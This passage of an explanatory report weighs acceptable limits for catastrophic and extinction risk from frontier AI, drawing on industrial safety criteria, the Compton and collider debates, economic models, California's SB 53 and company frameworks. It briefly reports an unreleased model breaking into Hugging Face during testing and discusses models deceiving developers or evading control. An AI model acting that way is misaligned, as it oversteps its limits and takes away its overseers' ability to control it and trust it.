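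Revision was slow in both industries. Aircraft types fly for decades, so a rule that takes 14 years to finish can still be useful. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so AI regulators would have to revise their methods much faster. They could not safely wait for catastrophes to reveal mistakes, but they could learn from near misses if developers reported them.

AI developers could adopt the rule that no single failure may cause a disaster without calculating any probability. A developer would assume that its misuse filter had failed and ask what else would prevent a disaster. It would also have to check that its safeguards were independent. For example, if the filter is a copy of the model it protects, the same cleverly worded request may get past both.

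## What limit makes sense when everyone could die?

Existing safety criteria give wildly different answers for an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If everyone would die, each person's yearly risk is the same as the yearly chance of the event, so HSE's broadly acceptable level permits a chance of 1 in a million. The two societal risk lines (F-N criteria) are far stricter. Extending the British point with a slope of 1 gives:

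0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1/10¹² a year

The Dutch guideline divides by the square of the number of deaths:

0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000² ≈ 2/10²³ a year

| Criterion | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British point, extended with slope 1 | About 1 in 10¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch guideline | About 2 in 10²³ | About 1 in 10¹³ |

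The loosest limit is about 64 million billion times the strictest. Regulators drew the societal lines for single industrial sites, so we shouldn't expect them to work for 8 billion deaths. But the individual limit also gives a strange result, because it would put a risk of 8,000 expected deaths a year in the region that usually needs no special effort, even though preventing those deaths is worth about $110 billion a year at the American value of a statistical life.

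All three criteria count only people alive now, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. They also assume that society survives an accident. Survivors of a chemical explosion can claim compensation, and investigators can find the cause so that regulators can tighten the rules. Nuclear power and aviation improved their targets this way. After extinction, nobody could correct a limit that had been too loose. Having avoided extinction so far would also be little evidence that the limit was strict enough, since that would be true under any limit until humanity died out.

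### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set off a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Hans Bethe's estimates suggested that the bomb would not get hot enough to start such a reaction, but nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates, as Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains. According to CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, Compton said the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not ignite the air or sea.

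No number appeared in print until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He reportedly told her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so his limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, during a war that killed tens of millions.

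In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could not find any calculation to support the figure. The Los Alamos analysis argued from established physics that the reaction would not spread. It mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might be more complicated than assumed, but did not estimate that probability. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had also written that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible, according to Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer really worry about setting the atmosphere on fire*.

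Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her account. If he did, the figure is evidence of how much risk one senior scientist would accept in wartime, but not of how dangerous the test was.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used this story in 2025 to urge AI companies to do a similar calculation. He and three students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is 300,000 times Compton's reported limit. (The article gives the limit as one in three million, which seems to be a slip.)

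Tegmark hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. Publishing estimates would at least let outsiders challenge them. But the physicists of 1945 could compare the heat a reaction would produce with the heat it would lose, while no comparable theory predicts whether people could control a superintelligent system. The constant also doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could agree that it was 5 per cent and still disagree about whether to proceed.

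### The collider debate

In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might produce a "killer strangelet". This hypothetical particle would fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction that consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

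Physicists reviewing the collider for Brookhaven used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during its planned ten years of operation. These ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. A second group, which included scientists from the European laboratory CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to obtain a bound of 1 in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

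Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population at the time:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected toll was at least as bad. The Brookhaven group's weakest bound allowed 60,000 expected deaths. In their first draft, the bound was ten times weaker, and they said it left "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, they removed the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population.

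In the physicists' defence, their figure was an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true risk was probably zero. Kent agreed, but replied that anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high. Likewise, if a safety test for AI shows only that the chance of extinction is below 1 per cent, the result is reassuring only to someone who would accept a 1 per cent chance.

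Kent derived a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million. An equally strict limit for a catastrophe that killed 6 billion people would be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. He then made a rough allowance for future generations by assuming that 10 billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, would inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That gives 10¹⁷ future lives and lowers the yearly limit to about 1 in 10²².

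These limits ignore benefits. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of such cases, points out that agencies may accept much higher risks when the benefits seem to outweigh them. Kent partly agreed, because physics research might lead to a discovery that saved many lives. His comparison with 120 certain deaths is harder to dismiss, because he expected people to refuse to accept those deaths even after considering what they could learn from the collider.

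Kent's criticism of the procedure does not depend on his numbers. Nobody had agreed on an acceptable limit beforehand, so physicists and administrators connected with the laboratories calculated a bound and then judged whether it was low enough. He understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original assessment, and he knew of no attempt to renew the approval after the assessment was revised. He wanted public agreement on limits well before any risky experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

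### Humanity's natural risk of extinction

People involved in the collider decisions also discussed an "asteroid test", which would permit an artificial extinction risk if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put the natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, based on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. They considered it probably below 1 in 87,000, since at that rate the chance would have been about 10 per cent. Using the longer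 survival of the whole genus *Homo*, they obtained a probable upper bound of 1 in 870,000.

These bounds help show how large a risk is. If the natural extinction rate is at most 1 in 870,000 a year, a single gamble with a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be as dangerous as at least 8,700 years of natural hazards. But a regulator who adopted that rate as a limit for AI would repeat the collider physicists' mistake, because the true natural rate could be far lower. The limit would also allow about 9,200 expected deaths a year.

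Kent rejected the asteroid test more generally, because one danger does not entitle anyone to create another. Some asteroid impacts are also avoidable. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. An AI risk far above the natural rate would greatly worsen humanity's prospects, but a risk below that rate still needs some other justification.

### What would justify a risk of extinction?

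Economists have tried to supply that justification by comparing the risk with AI's possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled an AI that could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. His results depend mainly on γ (gamma), a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

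Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. He therefore gives a year of life today a value of 6 and death a value of 0. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7. Anyone choosing between today's living standards forever and a gamble on infinite consumption should accept a chance of extinction of at most:

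1 − 6/7 ≈ 14 per cent

Ordinary economic growth would provide some of the gain without the gamble, which lowers the limit to about 7 per cent in Jones's model. His main results give the highest one-off risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
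| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives matter a lot in the model because extra years, unlike extra consumption, do not quickly lose their value. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar model, also finds that very little extinction risk is acceptable when γ is above 1, however much AI accelerates growth.

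Jones does not offer these figures as policy, and he shows that such results can change sharply with the assumed risk. In a simpler version with γ equal to 1, an AI that brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction is worth running for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the best choice is not to use the AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

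Even the lowest limit in this table, 1.9 per cent, is 19,000 times HSE's 1 in a million, though Jones's figure is for a single decision and HSE's is for each year. Jones's limits are high partly because he assumes enormous benefits, but his method also allows high risks for small benefits. In his simpler model, a risk is worth taking if six times the chance of extinction is less than the proportional gain in consumption. A release that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1 per cent would justify a risk of up to 1 in 6,000, or about 1.3 million expected deaths.

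Jones also acknowledges that his model treats 10 per cent of the population dying the same as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he says that accounting for this could lower the limits. The model also assumes a single decision-maker for the whole world. In practice, poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and might accept risks that rich people would refuse.

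### The case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on the possibility of longer life. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

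In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live for another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy if the chance of universal death were below:

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

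This compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom is more interested in when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In his models, launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the danger is extreme and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the system to study, so in many cases he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

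The case for hurrying is much weaker if medicine can extend life without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years at present death rates.

Bostrom's models also assume that people are fairly willing to gamble with their lives, though he observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Yet Jones gives an example in which a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to double life expectancy. If most people would refuse that bet for themselves, a government would need a strong reason to make it for them.

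Surgery also differs from a launch because a patient can refuse an operation. Old and seriously ill people might reasonably want to launch early, while healthy young people have more to lose. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour moving faster. That may be a good argument to put to voters, but it does not give a company the right to decide for them.

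In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the paper's calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems" and feared that people would still quote it to support faster development. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

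### Future generations and tiny probabilities

Longtermists, who hold that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, reach a very different conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of humanity, because the survivors could eventually rebuild civilisation. On Kent's assumption of 10¹⁷ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. A century's delay would take up only a ten-millionth of a billion years, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10 million.

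Jones's model partly supports this reasoning. When he puts more weight on the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future raises the limit, from 30 per cent to 91 per cent when γ is 2. Future generations would live longer too, so a longtermist who expects AI to bring such permanent benefits could accept a high risk. The case for very low limits is therefore strongest if humanity can get most of those benefits later and more safely.

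The answer also depends on whether preventing someone from existing is a loss at all, and to whom. Kent thought it was a loss, but admitted that the question was difficult. Another problem is that tiny probabilities can dominate every decision. Suppose a government must choose between saving a million people for certain and reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the reduction would save 10 million lives in expectation, so the calculation strongly favors it even if the probability is little more than a guess. No analyst could reliably detect such a small change, and a project meant to reduce the risk might increase it by as much in some other way.

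One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This avoids absurd choices, but the ignored risks can add up, as small risks to individuals do. A limit of 1 in 10²² is also impractical, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument would be far larger. But the risks in dispute with AI are not always tiny. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier attempt to find the best time to launch, concluded that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a "rational gamble for humanity". A person can reject calculations based on 1 in 10²² and still think a few per cent is far too much.

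### Extinction as a side constraint

Some people would refuse to weigh extinction against any benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a moral rule that limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Compton seems to have thought this way when he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But his reported limit of three in a million allows some risk, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

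A side constraint avoids assigning a value to the future, and it expresses the idea that nobody may gamble with everyone else's lives. It cannot require zero risk, because almost any large project has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A workable version might forbid an activity as long as it could still credibly cause extinction. The physicists of 1945 and 1999 could try to meet that standard with arguments from well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable argument that superintelligence is safe, so the constraint would forbid them to build it until they found one.

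Bostrom's main objection to such a ban would be that not building superintelligence is risky too, since superintelligence might help prevent pandemics and wars. If building it would cut the chance of extinction this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, including the risk from the AI itself, a ban would make humanity ten times as likely to die out. Defenders of the ban can reply that creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one, but this is hard to maintain when the people they want to protect would be much safer if superintelligence were built.

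A less absolute rule would set a ceiling that no ordinary benefit could justify exceeding, and allow people to weigh costs and benefits below it. HSE's top region works this way. A yearly ceiling of 1 in a million would rule out a gamble at any of the levels in Jones's table, even for infinite consumption. But it would be a billion times higher than the limit Kent derived without counting future generations.

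## How large must a harm from AI be to count as catastrophic?

Human extinction would be a catastrophe by any definition, but laws on frontier AI also apply the word to far smaller events, with the lowest threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Some researchers set the threshold at a million deaths. The choice of threshold affects which dangers a developer has to investigate and which it may leave to other laws.

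### The lines in American law

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

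- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The model need not be the only cause of the harm, but its contribution must be "material", and the law doesn't say how large that is. Falls in share values don't count as property damage. The law also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. That other source can't be a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't use this exclusion because a rival's model gives the same answers.

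The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exclusions, and also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. The original act set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

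An earlier California bill, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had a looser definition, but the governor vetoed it that year. It covered "critical harm" that a model caused or "materially enabled". This included weapons that caused "mass casualties", which it did not quantify, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A series of such attacks could count together, and the bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Unlike SB 53, it adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation.

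According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of the vetoed bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. An investigator would have had to work out what the attacker could have done without it. The phrase "materially contribute" does not clearly require that comparison.

### Why one company has two definitions

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if the danger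 is severe, plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is also rewriting the older framework, partly because an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

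| Definition | People harmed | Money | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons | No |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

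A company can reasonably keep a higher threshold for its most drastic precautions, but anyone told that a model poses no severe risk needs to know which definition the speaker is using. If the hypothetical release described earlier led to a biological weapon killing 1,000 people, the death toll would be 20 times California's threshold but still short of "thousands".

### What a severity line leaves open

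A minimum severity determines which harms are in scope but doesn't limit how likely they may be. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards, but the developers choose the thresholds. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 51 people, the release would not in itself break this law. HSE's criterion for industrial sites has almost the same minimum death toll, 50 or more, but also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

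The vetoed bill would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That would have been a limit on risk, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

A single threshold also doesn't rank the harms above it. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills everyone on Earth both count as catastrophic under SB 53.

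California uses a lower bar for reporting accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a loss of control that injures even one person. But late changes to the bill, summarised by the California State Assembly, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls. Regulators could fail to hear about near misses that they need to learn from.

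### Frauds, hospitals and elections

Suppose a million people each lose $1,100 to AI-run scams, a total of $1.1 billion. If one AI system ran the whole campaign unsupervised, this would be theft by false pretence on a large enough scale, and a prosecutor could argue that the campaign was a single incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. If thousands of criminals used the system separately, the losses would come from thousands of incidents, and most of the criminals would be supervising the system.

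The single-incident rule prevents small harms from adding up until almost any popular product counts as catastrophic, and other laws already deal with ordinary fraud. But copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so one flaw can cause a million similar losses that a single repair might prevent. A rule that added up losses with a common cause in the model would handle this case better.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a group of hospitals and 60 patients die because treatment comes too late. "Materially contribute" seems broad enough to include indirect deaths. Proving them is harder, since investigators might find 60 more deaths than usual without knowing which patients would have lived without the attack. The oversight condition creates a larger gap. If human hackers directed the model throughout, the attack would seem to fall outside SB 53 no matter how many people died. The vetoed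 bill would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

A slow loss of democratic control is the hardest case to classify. Over ten years, a ruling party might use AI to manipulate voters, watch its opponents and replace officials who could refuse its orders. This could happen without any deaths or property loss, so the harm would never meet a threshold measured in deaths and dollars, and there would be no single incident to identify as the catastrophe.

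In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its *Preparedness Framework* and said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying (Fortune, 2025). Its newer compliance document covers election interference, partly to meet European rules, which define "systemic risk" more broadly. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it.

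Some researchers define catastrophe more broadly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts severe disruption of the global social and political order as well as several million deaths, and includes gradual loss of control among the risks. Even this definition might exclude the end of democracy in one country.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

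To compare a deadly attack with a costly one, an analyst needs an exchange rate between deaths and money. The usual choice is the value of a statistical life, which was $13.7 million at the US Department of Transportation for 2024. SB 53 implies a rate of its own:

$1 billion ÷ 50 deaths = $20 million per death

Legislators may simply have picked round numbers. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the thresholds at 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. Lowering the first threshold to 50 deaths doubled the implied value to $20 million per death. OpenAI's thresholds of "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply something like $100 million per death.

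The rate can decide which of two disasters is worse. Suppose that a biological attack kills 60 people, while a cyberattack kills nobody but destroys property worth $1.1 billion:

| Source of the rate | Value per death | Value of 60 deaths | Worse disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | $10 million | $600 million | Cyberattack |
| US Department of Transportation | $13.7 million | $822 million | Cyberattack |
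| SB 53 | $20 million | $1.2 billion | Biological attack |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | About $100 million | About $6 billion | Biological attack |

The ranking changes at about $18.3 million per death. SB 53 does not add deaths and property damage together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore fall below both of the law's thresholds, although its total harm would be $1.7 billion at the law's implied rate of $20 million per death.

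The financial estimates in such comparisons are also uncertain, because nobody has insurance records for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Health economists often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead of counting deaths. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. A death costs as many DALYs as the years the person would otherwise have lived, while each year with an injury counts as a fraction between 0 and 1, depending on how disabling it is. Suppose that one attack kills 60 people who each had 10 years left, and another leaves 60 young people with an injury of weight 0.3 for 50 years:

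60 × 10 = 600 DALYs and 60 × 0.3 × 50 = 900 DALYs

The injuries are worse when measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), while the killings are worse when measured by the number of deaths. SB 53 treats 60 deaths and 60 serious injuries alike. Critics object that DALYs give less weight to the deaths of older people.

A simpler approach is to sort harms into severity bands, such as 1 for negligible and 5 for catastrophic. Bands can include harms that nobody knows how to price. But they are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another, so averaging the band numbers can mislead. Suppose each band stands for ten times as many deaths as the one below, from 1 death in band 1 to 10,000 in band 5. A harm sure to fall in band 3 and one equally likely to fall in band 1 or band 5 both average 3, but the first kills 100 people and the second kills about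 5,000 on average.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used bands of this kind in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study in which experts gave their judgements, saw how the group answered and could then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they estimated how likely the harm was to fall into each of five bands, across ten areas that included physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of the top band: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

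If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power.

All 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The experts considered the general public and AI users most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to bodies such as governments and regulators.

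MIT comments that most established frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That chance is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. But a risk can reach the top band through either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a single severe hurricane can do that much damage. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome is therefore not a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. The two thresholds imply only $100,000 per death, a two-hundredth of SB 53's ratio. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would not give a valid total.

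Despite these reservations, the study is useful evidence of what definitions based on deaths and property losses leave out. The experts placed concentration of power and false information among the five most severe risks, but SB 53 covers either one only if it leads to deaths or property losses through one of the listed kinds of conduct.

### Can a lost election have a price?

The study puts the collapse of democratic norms in the same band as a million deaths, a comparison that some people would reject altogether. No payment can restore a stolen election the way insurance money can rebuild a bridge. Asking people what they would pay to keep a right doesn't solve the problem, because rich people can pay more and votes are supposed to count equally. Rights are also meant to protect people when others would gain by violating them, and putting a price on a right makes a sufficiently profitable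 violation acceptable. Citizens who lose political control also lose their means of correcting a government that has weighed other harms badly against each other.

People who favour a common scale reply that officials make these trade-offs anyway. Suppose that reading every user's private conversations with AI models would prevent 50 deaths a year. A government that forbids this gives up a benefit worth $685 million a year at the American value of a statistical life, and one that requires it has decided that the lives matter more than the privacy. If a government doesn't write down its reasoning, the public has little to challenge. Leaving a harm off the scale can also amount to valuing it at zero. SB 53, for example, gives no weight to a loss of democracy that kills nobody and destroys no property.

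The reply is a good reason to state trade-offs openly, but it doesn't prove that a general price exists. The government that refused to read everyone's messages to prevent 50 deaths might agree to do it to prevent 5,000, or to read only the messages of a few suspects. Like the patient deciding about an operation, it is choosing among particular options. A regulator could set a separate severity line for political harms, described in words such as "the loss of free national elections", and say publicly what it gave up to prevent them. Citizens could then dispute its decision without first agreeing on what an election is worth in dollars.

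## Should safeguards be triggered by estimated risk or by what a model can do?

Developers need a definition of which harms count as catastrophic, but they also need a warning before those harms occur. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to set thresholds for this purpose. The commitments, which Koessler and colleagues quote, allowed thresholds based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

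Most companies chose to trigger safeguards by what a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks of this kind in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had done so by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

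### Four kinds of threshold

| Threshold | What it measures | What happens when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation that went into training | The developer faces extra testing, reporting or security duties |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Stated safeguards become necessary before the developer goes further |
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm is and how severe it would be | The developer must reduce the risk or stop |
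| Red line | Whether the model does, or could do, something forbidden | The developer must stop, whatever the benefits |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it. European law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. But compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous, though a small, efficient model could be dangerous while a much larger one is harmless.

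Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that models improve through more pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were also finding other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a filter to pick out models for closer examination.

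A red line applies regardless of safeguards or benefits. For example, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed a red line against AI systems that can make copies of themselves, or improve themselves, unless people expressly approve and help. Someone still has to decide how strong the evidence that a system can do this must be, so a red line needs a test just as a capability threshold does.

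Some companies start from the outcomes they want to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta as an example. Meta lists outcomes it considers intolerable and the ways an attacker could use a model to cause them. It then tests whether an attacker could carry out any of these scenarios with its model but not without it. This approach keeps attention on the harm, but it works only for scenarios the company has thought of.

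### Working back from a risk limit to a capability

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model of the steps by which an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Reaching that level triggers safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly used limits on deaths to set a target for reactor damage.

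An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose that a regulator allows a release to add at most 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Without the model, 20 groups a year attempt an attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average:

20 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

For each level of ability, analysts estimate how many groups would try and how often they would succeed:

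| What the model can do | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | – |
| Explain published research | 20 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 24 | 4 |
| Work out why an experiment failed | 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Guide a novice through the whole process | 30 | 10 in 10,000 | 300 | 280 |

A model that can only explain published research stays within the limit of 10 added deaths, but one that can work out why an experiment failed exceeds it. The developer therefore uses the ability to diagnose failed experiments as its capability threshold. Testers can check for this ability before release by comparing how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. If the model has it, the developer must add safeguards. Safeguards that removed three-quarters of the added risk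 would cut the added deaths from 20 to 5, and the release could go ahead.

From then on, the developer can decide about each release from test results, without estimating the whole risk again. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. The number of groups attempting attacks, for example, changes the risk without changing the model's test score. If only 4 groups a year tried, help with failed experiments would add 4 deaths and need no safeguards. If 100 tried, even explaining published research would add 20 deaths.

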